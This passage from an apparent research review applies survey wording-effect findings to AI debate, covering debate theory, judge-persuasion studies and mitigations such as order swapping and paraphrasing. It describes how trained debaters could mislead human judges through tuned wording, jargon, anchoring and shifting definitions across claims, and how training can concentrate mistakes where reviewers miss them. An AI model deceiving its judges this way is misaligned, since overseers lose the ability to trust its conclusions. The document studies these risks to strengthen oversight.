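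The same distinction applies to survey questions. Many Labs 1 provides strong evidence that a scale's range affects how much television people report watching. The evidence that it affects reports of other behaviour comes from several dozen earlier experiments, which Norbert Schwarz and Fritz Strack mention in a commentary printed with Monin and Oppenheimer's. For "forbid" and "allow", only the experiments that varied the issue showed how much the size of the shift varies.

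Schwarz and Strack also objected to the scales in the television question. The original scales divided at two and a half hours because Germans in 1983 watched a little over two hours a day. Americans in 2013 watched about five, so, they argued, both scales may have seemed low to them and the project had not really repeated the experiment. The replication team replied that its participants were mostly students, who watch much less than other adults, and that it would have been unlikely to find an effect as large as the original if the set-up had failed. The reply is persuasive for this sample, but anyone who wants to use the effect in a new population should still base the scales on that population's actual behavior.

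### Weak opinions and schooling

Survey researchers have long assumed that edits mainly change the answers of people with weak opinions. Cantril wrote in 1944 that people whose thinking is solidly structured will probably give the same answer however a question is worded, and Payne and Converse later said much the same. The results on climate change fit this idea loosely. Americans had heard about global warming for decades, and most edits to questions about it changed answers little, while the largest shift was on cap and trade, which fewer people understand. But this evidence compares topics, not people with weaker and stronger opinions, and the cap-and-trade edit was also one of the heaviest.

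An opinion can also be strong without being consistent. In the 1989 work by Tourangeau and colleagues, answers moved most among people who considered the issue important but had mixed feelings about it. Even people with strong opinions can answer differently when an edit changes what the question refers to, as using the word "welfare" may.

Education is easier to measure than strength of opinion, and in 1996 Narayan and Krosnick found seven kinds of effect that were larger among less educated people, including acquiescence, answer order, the forbid/allow asymmetry and the effect of offering "no opinion". Newer evidence is less consistent. In ten of their 144 tests, Chen and colleagues found an effect only among people who had not been to college, and in one or two only among people who had. This matches the direction of the 1996 finding, but in only a small share of the tests. Differences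 between Democrats and Republicans followed no pattern. Education seems to be a useful predictor of these effects for hard questions asked by telephone, where Gallup's experiments showed a clear difference, and a weak predictor elsewhere.

### Which edits have predictable effects

The direction of a shift is easiest to predict when an edit changes what respondents have to do, such as agreeing with a statement or choosing from a list, because people use the same habits and shortcuts for these tasks on almost any topic. When an edit changes the content of a question, the result depends on what the words mean to the people answering, and even specialists can guess wrong, as the "Economists say" question suggests.

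The table ranks edits by the rough middle of the shifts that experiments have found. The figures for "don't know" and middle options count people who stop taking a side, so they can't be compared directly with the others. Many of the larger figures come from questions that researchers chose because they expected an effect, so an untested question of the same kind will probably shift less. The figure for two spoken answers comes from a complete set of experiments, so it is safer to generalise.

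| Edit | Typical shift (points) | Predictability of direction | Strength of replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing an answer instead of leaving the question open | 0–57, depending on the answer | Good: listed answers usually gain | Fair: several experiments, mostly by one team |
| Offering "don't know" | 15–25 towards "don't know", more on obscure issues | Good for the number who abstain, poor for the balance between sides | Strong |
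| Giving a low or high range for reported behaviour | About 20 | Good: reports move towards the range | Strong |
| Renaming a policy | 0–45 | Poor without a test of the names | Strong for "welfare", mixed for other names |
| Asking first about the same right for the other side | 4–36 | Good where one side is more popular | Strong, though the size varies |
| Offering a middle answer | 10–20 towards the middle, sometimes more | Good for the middle, poor for the balance between sides | Strong |
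| Reordering a long written list | 5–17 for answers near the ends | Good: early answers gain | Fair |
| Replacing "allow" with "forbid" | 0–21 | Fair: usually fewer people oppose by saying "yes, forbid" | Strong for the direction, weak for the size |
| Asking for agreement instead of naming the positions | 5–14 | Good: towards the statement | Strong |
| Asking first about a stronger case, as with abortion | 3–21 | Fair for abortion, poor for new topics | Strong for abortion only |
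| Adding a word that names a value, such as "freedom" | 0–8 | Fair: upwards where people hold the value | Mixed: significant in 5 of 11 countries |
| Reversing two spoken answers | About 2 on average | Fair: the last answer tends to gain | Strong |
| Spelling out "or not" in full, or changing a minor word | Usually too small to detect | Poor | Fair: few topics, small samples |

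## What the findings imply for claims put to judges in AI debates

AI debate is meant for questions that are too hard for people to check on their own. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes it as a game in which two AI systems answer the same question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge picks as the winner the system that gave the most true and useful information, and training makes both systems better at winning.

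"AI safety via debate" gives the example of two systems asked where to go on holiday, one of which answers Alaska and the other Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer, until the first system says the judge's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that the express service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to compare everything about the two places, because the debaters identify the deciding point.

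AI debate rests on the hope that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, a system that lies will usually lose to one that exposes the lie, and training will favour honesty. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question, though they proved that with a reliable judge and perfect debaters, debate could settle far harder problems than the judge could check alone.

"AI Safety via Debate" also reports a small experiment with an image classifier as the judge. The judge could identify a handwritten digit from six random pixels 59.4% of the time. When two debaters who saw the whole image took turns revealing pixels to support different digits, the judge sided with the correct digit for 88.9% of images. With random pixels, the judge's mistakes were fairly scattered, but the lies that succeeded in debate were mostly claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9. Debate made mistakes rarer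 but concentrated them where this judge was easiest to fool. These debaters could choose which pixels to reveal but could not lie about them, whereas debaters who use words have more freedom.

### Training rewards wording that wins

If one way of presenting a claim wins more often than another, training will favour it, even if no one intended this. Suppose the honest debater wins 65% of debates, and a particular phrase adds 5 percentage points to the chances of whoever uses it. Training will still reward honesty, but it will also teach both debaters to use the phrase. If the phrase helps both equally, its effects may cancel. The danger is greater when a phrase works only for false claims, or when only one debater has learned it.

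Irving and colleagues admitted that training a system to be convincing sounds like training it to deceive, but answered that its opponent gains by pointing out deception. The evidence so far suggests that this partly works. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, describe two recent training experiments. In Wells and colleagues' experiment, training with a weaker model as judge raised accuracy on mathematical problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, systems trained by debate exploited flaws in their reward less than systems trained by a standard method. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) similarly argues that when AI agents do alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems behave as intended, optimisation pressure concentrates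 the agents' mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

AI systems are already good at persuading people in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports an experiment in which people rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100 and then discussed it with an AI or a human persuader. The AI beat ordinary people by 8.2 points and the winners of a four-round persuasion tournament by 5.6. Unlike in a debate, nobody argued the other side. The AI's instructions were to persuade by providing information, so the result may reflect its choice of facts more than its wording.

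### What the theory assumes about judges

Several papers on the theory of debate limit how far small changes may move a verdict. The limit applies to the procedure that combines judges' answers and does not require the judges themselves to ignore wording.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, consider a long procedure M that depends on human judgement at some steps. A review of research on caffeine and learning, for example, might require someone to decide whether each study has a clear flaw. Let O stand for the judges. For each question z, O gives the probability that they answer yes. Now replace O with O′, a set of judges whose probabilities are different. The procedure is "K-Lipschitz" at O if, for every O′ and every input x:

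|P(M answers yes to x with O) − P(M answers yes to x with O′)| < K × the largest difference between O and O′ on any question z

The conclusion may therefore change by at most K times as much as the judges' answers do. A procedure that picks one of 100 questions at random and adopts the judges' answer has a K of about 1. A procedure that returns yes only if judges say yes to all 100 is far more sensitive. If each answer is independent and has a 99% chance of being yes, the procedure returns yes 37% of the time. At 98%, it returns yes only 13% of the time, so a one-point change in the answers changes the conclusion by about 23 points. The number of questions that real judges must answer grows with K², so the method saves effort only when K is small.

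This condition allows judges' answers to change when a question is reworded. The theory treats two wordings as two different questions, so judges could say yes to one 80% of the time and to the other 30% of the time without breaking any assumption. The condition does limit the effect of rewording indirectly if we let O be the judges' answers under one set of wordings and O′ their answers under another. If rewording moves no answer by more than 16 points, as in Rugg's forbid/allow figures, the result of a procedure with a K of 1 can move by at most 16 points. With a K of 7, the limit has no effect because it is above 100 points.

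A more serious gap is that the theory takes the judges' answers as the standard of truth. If a wording misleads the judges, a perfect debate will reproduce the conclusion they would have reached. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list wrong answers from judges as an open problem.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) adds a similar condition to a newer form of debate. One system breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the other assigns each a probability. The argument must be stable, meaning that small changes in those probabilities don't have a large effect on the main claim. (A 2026 revision corrected the paper's definition of stability.) The procedure rejects unstable arguments even when they are sound, so an honest system loses some debates it should have won, but a dishonest one gains nothing. This protects against conclusions that depend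 on tiny differences in judgement, but not against a bias that all the judges share.

That second problem worries people who have tried to write out a full argument for trusting debate. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) assumes that judges' random errors will average out over training, so that only systematic errors matter, such as those caused by claims that play on biases or emotions. A wording effect is systematic because it moves many people in the same direction. The argument therefore needs evidence that such errors are small, and the paper predicts that good human judgement will be one of the hardest parts to secure.

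*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) makes the assumption more exact. It assumes that judges are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, and that nobody knows which. That fraction depends on which questions are counted. People may err on 2% of the questions they ordinarily meet and on most of the questions that trained debaters steer them towards. The survey evidence has the same weakness as a guide to debate. About a fifth of the edits in the complete set of climate experiments had a detectable effect, but researchers chose which edits to test, and a debater would choose the ones that work.

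### One claim in many wordings

Suppose an inspector examined a bridge, found some rust and recorded a pass. A judge who hasn't seen the report has to decide what happened. The plainest question is "Did the bridge pass or fail its inspection?" The table gives one altered version of this question for each main kind of edit. The predictions are extrapolated from survey results, and nobody has tested them on this claim.

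| Edit | New version | What surveys predict | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for agreement | "Do you agree that the bridge passed?" | More verdicts of "passed", by perhaps 5–14 points | Good for the direction |
| Stating one side | "Did the bridge pass?" | At most a few more verdicts of "passed" | Low |
| Using an opposite verb | "Did the inspector forbid traffic?" instead of "Did the inspector allow traffic?" | More judges say the inspector did not forbid traffic than say the inspector allowed it | Fair for the direction, poor for the size |
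| Renaming the subject | "Did the bridge pass its safety audit?" | Anything from no shift to a very large one | Poor without a test |
| Naming a value | "Did the bridge pass the inspection that protects the public?" | 0–8 points, perhaps towards "passed" | Poor |
| Using a double negative | "Is it impossible that the bridge never passed?" | More mistakes, mostly at the expense of the answer that most judges believe | Good that mistakes rise |
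| Offering no verdict | "... or is there too little evidence to say?" | 15–25 points move to no verdict, more if the subject is obscure | Good for the number, poor for the balance |
| Offering a middle answer | "... or pass with reservations?" | 10–20 points or more move to the middle | Good for the number, poor for the balance |
| Listing the answers | "Did the inspector find rust, cracks or loose bolts?" instead of "What did the inspector find?" | Listed defects gain, and others almost disappear | Good |
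| Changing a range | "Were there 0–2, 3–5 or more than 5 defects?" instead of "0–10, 11–20 or more than 20?" | Lower estimates, unless judges know the number | Good for estimates |
| Reversing two answers | "Did the bridge fail or pass its inspection?" | About 2 points towards the last answer if someone reads the question aloud | Fair |
| Asking another question first | "Did the rustier bridge upstream pass?" | A shift in either direction | Poor |
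| Changing a minor word | "Has the bridge passed or failed its inspection?" | No detectable shift | Fair |

Most of these predictions come from questions about opinions, whereas whether the bridge passed inspection is a question of fact. But wording can also affect answers about facts when people have to guess. Surveys found wording effects on beliefs about political rumours and on how much television people said they watched. The effect of the answer scale on reported viewing disappeared when people could consult a programme guide. Most of these edits should likewise have less effect if the judge sees the inspector's signed report, so the predictions apply to the extent that the debate leaves the judge uncertain.

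Who controls each edit also matters. In the simplest form of debate, the organiser writes the question the judge rules on, and so decides whether to ask for agreement, let the judge give no verdict, or put "pass" before "fail". Survey results predict the direction of most of these edits' effects fairly well. The debaters choose the words of their own statements. They can call something a "safety audit" or a "routine check", mention the public, or bring up the bridge upstream. Survey results do not reliably predict which version of these statements will win. A debater could find out which does by trial and error during training, and the people running the debate might never learn why it chose those words.

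Debaters who break a question into smaller claims for the judge to decide also choose how those claims are worded. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* describes how a debater could exploit this by defining one term differently in different claims. For example, one claim might say that a bridge "passed" because the inspector did not close it, and another that every bridge that "passed" met the full safety standard. Each claim is acceptable on its own definition, but together they support the false conclusion that the bridge met the standard. A judge who sees only one of the claims cannot notice that the definition changed.

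### Debates about detective stories

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether the way a debater argues can change human verdicts. They had language models write debates about four detective stories with known culprits. One side accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Each side described the events, made its accusation and then gave a rebuttal. Each of 369 people read one debate, without seeing the story, and decided which side was right. They received $4.50, plus 50 cents for a correct verdict.

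Every story had one ordinary debate and 16 altered ones, for a total of 68 debates across all the stories. In each altered debate, one side used one of four techniques. The side accusing the culprit used each technique in some debates, and the side accusing the innocent suspect used it in others, so a technique could help either the true claim or the false one.

| Technique | What the debater did | Shift towards that side (points) | 95% interval | Judges who later identified the side |
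|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Kept returning to a fact from the opening | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 | 32% |
| Fallacy | Used one faulty form of reasoning, such as a false choice | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 | 24% |
| Jargon | Put ordinary evidence in legal or technical language | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 | 28% |
| Verbosity | Gave an additional reason with supporting facts | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 | 35% |
| All four | | 8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 | 30% |

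The combined shift is statistically significant, but none of the four techniques produced a significant shift on its own. With only 72 to 76 people judging each technique, the study is also too small to show whether one works better than another.

The 8.6-point benefit is an average across first and second speakers. In the ordinary debates, 70.8% of judges chose the side that spoke first. That share was 66.9% when the first side used a technique and 49.7% when the second side did, so the measured benefit came entirely from the second speaker. Only 72 people judged ordinary debates, however, so the 70.8% has a margin of error of about 10 points, and the difference between speakers may be partly chance. The safest comparison is between the two groups of debates in which one side used a technique. Moving the technique from one side to the other changed the share choosing the first side by 17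 points, and the reported 8.6 is half of that difference.

Judges could rarely tell when a debate had been altered. About 55% of those who read an altered debate reported noticing some bias, but so did 49% of those who read an ordinary one. The 30% who correctly named the altered side chose it less often than the others did (48% compared with 63%), but they were no better at identifying the culprit. Recognising the technique may have helped them resist it. However, they answered the question about bias after giving their verdict, and people who have just rejected a side may be quicker to call it biased.

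### What the detective study can and cannot establish

Judges in this study were right about 51% of the time in both ordinary and altered debates. Because the researchers gave the techniques to both sides equally often, the gains for the true and false sides cancelled out in the average. Anyone looking only at average accuracy would have missed the effect, just as a small net shift in a survey can hide many changed answers. Accuracy was low partly because the innocent suspect in each story was the one earlier readers had found most suspicious.

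The study is only partly about wording. Verbosity meant giving the judge an extra argument, and responding to more evidence is not obviously a mistake. A fallacy changes the reasoning, and anchoring changes what a debater repeats. Jargon comes closest to the wording changes tested in survey experiments, because it puts the same facts in different words. Its estimated effect is 7.2 points, but the data are consistent with anything from a small loss to a gain of 18 points.

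Liu and colleagues also screened the altered debates using six language models as judges. They kept a debate only if at least one model moved towards the altered side and none moved away, and they rewrote the others until they passed. The effect they found is therefore probably larger than the average effect of such techniques. It may be a better guide to what a trained debater could do, since training also keeps whatever works. The screened debates did affect people, but without a group of unscreened debates we can't tell how much the screening added to the effect.

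The opponents also had no chance to respond, because the researchers altered one side's speeches and left the other side's exactly as they had been in the ordinary debate. No opponent said that the jargon was empty or the choice was false. A real opponent could have made these objections, and debate depends on them. The experiment shows that these techniques can move judges when nobody points them out, but it didn't test whether they still work when an opponent can object.

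Finally, all of this evidence comes from four stories. The interval of 2.9 to 14.2 points reflects chance differences between judges, but not how the result might change with other stories or in a field such as science.

The study used only four stories, which matters most for its largest difference. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, which Liu and colleagues regard as a substantial effect of speaking order. But they fixed the order within each story, so the true side always spoke first in two stories and second in the other two. If the first pair was easier, accuracy would differ in the same way even if order had no effect. Among the judges who explained their verdicts, accuracy was 72% and 66% in the first pair, and 51% and 29% in the second. The six models, judging the ordinary debates, found the culprit in 5 of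 12 attempts when the true side spoke first and 8 of 12 when it spoke second. This hints that the first pair was not simply easier, though a story can be hard for people and easy for a model.

Carro and colleagues, however, had their debaters write simultaneously because an earlier experiment had found that judges can favour the second speaker. The survey results are little help here because they concern answers only a few words long. To separate the effect of speaking order from that of the story, researchers would have to run each debate in both orders.

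### Survey respondents and debate judges

A debate judge should be harder to sway than a survey respondent, for several reasons. The most important is that an opponent can correct misleading wording, which nobody does in a survey. If one debater calls a quick look at a bridge a "safety audit", the other can say what the inspector actually did.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of how much it matters whether an AI adviser has an opponent. Judges assessed factual claims about COVID-19 after either a debate or a conversation with a single AI adviser that argued for a randomly assigned side. When the single adviser argued for the wrong answer, only 49% of judges who had started with the right answer kept it. Across all single-adviser sessions, 27 to 41% of judges who started out right ended up wrong, depending on how confident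 they had been, compared with 12 to 20% in the debates.

An opponent can't correct every problem, because it has to notice the problem, spend part of a short statement on it and convince the judge that it matters. It also can't easily object to the judge's own habits, such as a tendency to agree or to prefer the answer in a certain position.

Judges usually have more reason than survey respondents to take care. Liu and colleagues paid judges for correct verdicts, but the judges were still swayed, and payment did not remove acquiescence in Hill and Roberts's surveys. Time may help more than payment. A telephone respondent answers within seconds, while judges in Rahman and colleagues' study spent about 11 minutes on each claim and could question the debaters. The extra time and questioning should reduce effects that come from satisficing, but they should do less about a word that changes what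 people think the claim means, because careful readers notice the word too.

Other differences make judges more vulnerable to these effects. Debate is meant for questions that people can't answer without help, and wording tends to matter more when people know little about the subject.

The debater can also try many wordings, while a survey researcher compares two or three. Suppose the effects of different phrasings of a claim follow a bell curve centered on zero, with a standard deviation of 3 points. A phrasing picked at random would usually have little effect. The best of 10 would typically gain 4.6 points, the best of 100 would gain 7.5, and the best of 1,000 would gain 9.7. These figures are illustrative, since nobody knows the real spread.

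Finding the best wording by testing it on human judges would be expensive. By the formula for survey samples, distinguishing a 5-percentage-point difference from chance takes about 1,570 verdicts on each version. But Irving and colleagues proposed training models to predict human verdicts, because human time is expensive, and a debater can practise against such a model as often as its developers allow. What the debater learns will work on people only where the model correctly predicts how wording affects their verdicts.

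Survey effects probably overstate how much wording would sway attentive judges who hear both sides, provided nobody has tuned the statement to persuade them. A debater that has practised on thousands of verdicts could produce larger effects than those found in surveys. Nobody has yet measured how much such a debater gains from wording alone when its opponent can object.

### Debates that made judges more accurate

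Debate has improved human judgement in several experiments. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges answered questions about short stories that they could not read. They were right 84% of the time after a debate between two people who had read the story, and 74% after hearing from a single person who might be arguing for the wrong answer. When AI systems took the place of these people, accuracy was 78% after a debate and 80% after hearing from a single system, which was not a significant difference. Earlier experiments with similar questions but only one or two turns had found no benefit from debate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports three explanations for why the later debates between people helped when the earlier ones had not: they lasted until the judge was satisfied, the judge could not see the story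 at all, and the judge could ask questions.

Khan and colleagues (2024) also hid the source text from the judges. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and making the debaters more persuasive improved the results. This is the best evidence against the fear that persuasive skill favours whoever is wrong, because skill gave more help to the side that was right, at least when that side could point to a text.

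In two recent studies of judges' prior beliefs, human judges became more accurate after a debate but showed no clear gain with a single adviser. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and went from 61.4% to 60.0% with a single adviser. Carro and colleagues used claims about little-known technologies and chose judges so that about half began with a mistaken general belief. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser made no significant difference. Debate helped model judges less reliably. Accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% with GPT-5.2 as the judge and fell from 85.3% to 78.9% with Claude Sonnet 4, though the fall was not quite statistically significant.

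These gains are compatible with the shift Liu and colleagues found. The accuracy studies compared debate with no debate or with a single adviser, and did not test the same arguments in different words. Liu and colleagues did not ask judges for a verdict before the debate, so their study can't show whether debate helped. Their judges also got no source to check from the debaters and could not ask questions.

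Whether training favours honesty depends on how the truth's advantage compares with the advantage from wording. If the true side wins 70% of debates, as in Rahman and colleagues' experiment, and only the false side can use a technique that gains 8.6 points, the true side would still win about 61%, and honesty would remain the better strategy. If the true side instead started at Carro and colleagues' 57.6%, the same technique would reduce its win rate to 49%, and training would no longer favour the truth. This comparison is rough because the figures come from different tasks and judges, but a wording effect of the size ordinarily found in surveys could cancel the truth's advantage on questions where that advantage is small.

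## Ways to keep wording from deciding the verdict

Survey researchers can rarely prove that one wording is right, so they mostly try to stop any single wording or order from deciding the result. They rotate the order of the answers, state both sides, offer a direct choice instead of a statement to agree with, test questions on a few people first, and average over several versions. Each method has a counterpart in debate, though some transfer better than others.

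### Swapping the speaking order

Gallup rotates the order of answers in its telephone polls, and California rotates the order of names on its ballots. Rotation cancels the average effect of order. In a debate, this would mean having each side speak first in front of half the judges.

Suppose two sides are equally good and speaking first raises a side's chance of winning from 50% to 60%. Each side wins 60% of the verdicts when it speaks first and 40% when it speaks second, which averages 50% if each speaks first equally often. Balancing the order this way is enough for training, where rewards average out over many debates. It does not help someone who acts on a single verdict, because that judge heard only one order and still leaned towards whoever spoke first.

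A stricter rule would give the debate to two judges in opposite orders and accept a verdict only if they agree. If the sides are equally good and the first speaker wins 60% of the time, the judges agree on each side in 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% of cases, which leaves 52% undecided. Order accounts for only 2 points of that, because the judges would disagree half the time even without an order effect. If the true side wins a share p of verdicts on average, and speaking first adds d to that share while speaking second subtracts d, the undecided share is 2p(1−p) + 2d². The table uses a d of 10 points.

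| True side's average win rate | Both judges choose it | Both choose the false side | Undecided | True side's share of agreed verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24% | 24% | 52% | 50% |
| 60% | 35% | 15% | 50% | 70% |
| 70% | 48% | 8% | 44% | 86% |
| 80% | 63% | 3% | 34% | 95% |

If judges are right 70% of the time, about the accuracy in Rahman and colleagues' debates, the rule makes accepted verdicts much more reliable but leaves 44% of cases undecided. Most of the gain comes from having a second judge. Two judges who heard the same order would agree on the true side in 50% of cases and on the false side in 10%, so 83% of their agreed verdicts would be right. The calculation also assumes that judges make mistakes independently. If a misleading phrase fools both, they will agree on the wrong answer.

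Swapping also fails when going first helps one side more than the other. Suppose the sides are again equally good, but going first adds 10 points for an honest debater and 20 for a dishonest one, who can give the judge a false impression before anyone objects. The honest side wins 60% of verdicts when it goes first and 30% when it goes second, averaging 45%. Nobody can detect the problem from these two percentages, because they would be the same if the honest side had a weaker case, one that would win 45% of verdicts without any order effect, and going first added 15 points for either side.

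### Stating the question neutrally

A debate organiser can write the judge's question to name both outcomes, as in "Did the bridge pass or fail its inspection?" The survey experiments suggest that briefly mentioning the other side is enough. They more strongly support avoiding agree/disagree statements, so a judge should choose between two answers instead of accepting or rejecting a claim.

That is harder to arrange when debaters break a question into smaller claims and word each one themselves. The rules could require the opponent to supply a rival answer for each claim, so that "the rust was superficial" appears beside "the rust had reached the supporting steel". But the verdict would then depend partly on how well the opponent chose the rival answer, just as answers about the fuel law could depend on which counterargument the question included.

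The organiser can also let the judge return no verdict. In surveys, a "don't know" option seems to remove guesses mainly on obscure issues. Debate is meant for issues of that kind, so the case for offering the option is stronger in debate than in an ordinary poll.

Unlike a survey, training requires the organiser to decide how to score "no verdict" for the debaters. If it counts as half a win for each, a debater with a 30% chance of winning can raise its expected score from 0.3 to as much as 0.5 by confusing the judge. Scoring it as a loss for both removes that incentive but punishes an honest debater when the evidence is inconclusive.

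### Trying the question out first

In a cognitive interview, a researcher asks a volunteer the draft question, then asks what the words meant to them and how they reached their answer. *Pretesting Survey Questions Via Web Probing* (Lenzner and Neuert, 2017) compared 20 such interviews with written follow-up questions to 508 people online, using four German questions about citizenship and national identity. When asked about voting in "national elections", more than half of each group also thought of other elections. In the interviews, 15% took "civil disobedience" to mean violence, as did 12% online.

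Both methods led to the same revisions of all four questions, but the same two researchers analysed both sets of answers and could have carried ideas from one to the other, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. On three of the four questions, the misunderstandings pushed answers in a consistent direction. For instance, people who thought of violence rated the right to civil disobedience as less important.

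Fowler (2004), in *More on the value of split ballots*, argues that even experts can't reliably predict how much rewording a question will change the results. He describes six experiments on questions that researchers had already tested in interviews. Adding examples such as chopping wood and scrubbing floors to a question about strenuous tasks raised the average answer from 2.7 to 4.7 days a month. Adding examples of dental specialists to a question about visits to the dentist made no significant difference, but with fewer than 80 people per version, that experiment could have missed a shift of more than 10 points.

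The most useful of Fowler's examples combines interviews with a split ballot. The interviews had shown that people disagree about what counts as a "medical condition". With the usual questions, which begin by asking about conditions lasting three months, 38% of about 340 health plan members were counted as having a chronic condition. With questions that began with doctor visits and prescriptions, 56% of a similar group were. The interviews gave a reason to trust the second figure, which the split ballot alone could not have done.

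Before a debate, an organiser could similarly ask a few trial judges what they think "passed its inspection" means. If some think it means that the bridge is safe and others that the inspector left it open, the organiser can set a definition that both debaters have to use. This would also make it harder for a debater to switch meanings between claims.

### Averaging over several wordings

Kalton and Schuman's advice to ask about an important matter in several ways is easy to follow when the judge is a language model, because each extra verdict takes little effort. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, shows why this is worth doing and why it can disappoint. Zhang collected six models' responses to 400 requests from HarmBench, a test of whether AI systems comply with harmful requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged every response under 12 versions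 of its instructions.

All 12 versions of the judge prompt defined harm in the same way. They differed in whether they told the judge to examine a response claim by claim or as a whole, and in whether they gave it the role of an expert. Each of the four combinations had three wordings. For one model, DeepSeek V3, the share of responses judged harmful varied by 24 points, from 13.3% to 37.5%. Rewording within a single combination accounted for as much as 20 points.

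Those figures compare the most extreme versions, so they exaggerate the difference between two typical ones. The 12 results for DeepSeek V3 have a standard deviation of about 9 points. If the wordings were independent, the average of four would have a standard deviation of about 4.4 points, and the average of all 12 about 2.5.

But they do not look independent. The third wording gave the highest figure for DeepSeek V3 in every combination. Across the four combinations, the harmful share averaged 24.3% with the first wording, 18.6% with the second and 35.8% with the third. Averaging four instructions from the third set would give a stable result about 17 points above the average from the second. As with an index of similar survey questions, averaging can't remove a slant that the wordings share.

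Changing the instructions affected comparisons between models less than it affected the percentages. DeepSeek V3 always ranked as the least safe of the six, and rankings under different instructions mostly agreed, but models with similar scores often changed places. The percentage for copyright changed most, by 40 points, perhaps because it is debatable whether a paraphrase of a protected text is harmful. The judge found no harmful responses about harassment under any wording, so that percentage did not change. Zhang had no human verdicts for comparison, so the experiment can't show which instructions were best.

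In a debate, averaging over different wordings matters most for the debaters' own speeches. Someone other than the debaters could paraphrase each speech in several ways and show different versions to different judges. A phrase that won only because training had tuned it would then lose much of its advantage. The paraphrases would have to keep every fact and qualification, and they would not change what the debater chose to mention.

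### Giving one person both versions

Krosnick preferred giving each version of a question to a separate group rather than giving one person both, partly because people who see both may try to be consistent. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston tested this concern in six experiments in 2021 and found no significant bias.

In *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025) repeated the test with 13,163 Americans from three online panels, one of them recruited by random sampling. Each person took part in six experiments. Two, chosen at random, measured the person's answer once, and the other four measured it twice. In three of the experiments, people received new information or arguments between the two measurements. In the other three, they answered questions about two versions of a policy.

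In 16 of the 18 comparisons (six experiments in three panels), the effect was smaller when people answered twice, although most of the differences were not individually significant. On a scale from 0 to 1, support for spending in the random sample was 0.20 higher for "assistance to the poor" than for "welfare" when each person answered one version, and 0.16 higher when they answered both. The gap also shrank in the other two panels, by 20% and 33%. Peyton and colleagues had found no such reduction, but one of this size is easy to miss.

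Jordan and colleagues still recommend measuring twice in most cases, because the gain in precision usually outweighs the small bias. With separate groups, detecting a 5-point shift takes about 1,570 judges per version (3,140 in all). If each judge gives both verdicts, the total is about 1,570 × (1 − r), where r is the correlation between a judge's two verdicts. An r of 0.6 gives about 630 judges. If judges' wish to be consistent shrinks the shift to 4 points, the total rises to about 980, still less than a third of the number needed with separate groups.

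A debate organiser could ask a judge the final question in one wording, then ask it again in a different wording after several other cases. If the verdict changes, the organiser could treat the case as undecided. Speaking order is harder to test this way, because a judge who has already read the debate can't read it afresh in the opposite order.

### Human feedback as a survey

AI developers already collect human judgements on a large scale, mostly without these precautions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's responses, and training steers the model towards responses they would rate highly. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position*, pointed out that few AI researchers have training in data collection and summarised what survey methodology could teach them.

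D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, argue that RLHF is partly a survey and partly content moderation, because it turns people's judgements into rules about what a model may say. They find that, as a survey, it falls short of established standards on whether the questions measure what they are meant to, whom the raters represent, and how developers combine and interpret the answers. Developers tell raters in advance what a good response is, then filter out disagreements or collapse them into one label. A developer who instructed debate judges in the same way would partly decide the verdicts before the debate began.

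The layout of the rating task also matters. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) had 917 people label 3,000 tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither, and randomly assigned each person to one of five layouts.

| Layout | Labelled hate speech | Labelled offensive |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
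| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

The single screen produced the fewest labels of either kind. Kern and colleagues suspect it is the most common layout in practice because it needs the fewest clicks. When people went through all the tweets twice, they used each label less often on the second pass, perhaps because they were tired. The classifiers that Kern and colleagues trained on the five sets of labels also made different predictions about new tweets. Irving and colleagues proposed training a model to predict human judges' debate verdicts, and such a model could likewise learn the effects of the form the judges used.

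Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for wording effects in existing feedback data. In one dataset, 100 people had rated how harmful various requests were, from 0 to 100, and three pairs of requests had roughly the same meaning but different wording. The same person's ratings for a pair were within 15 points in 70.8% of cases but more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a similar request worded differently.

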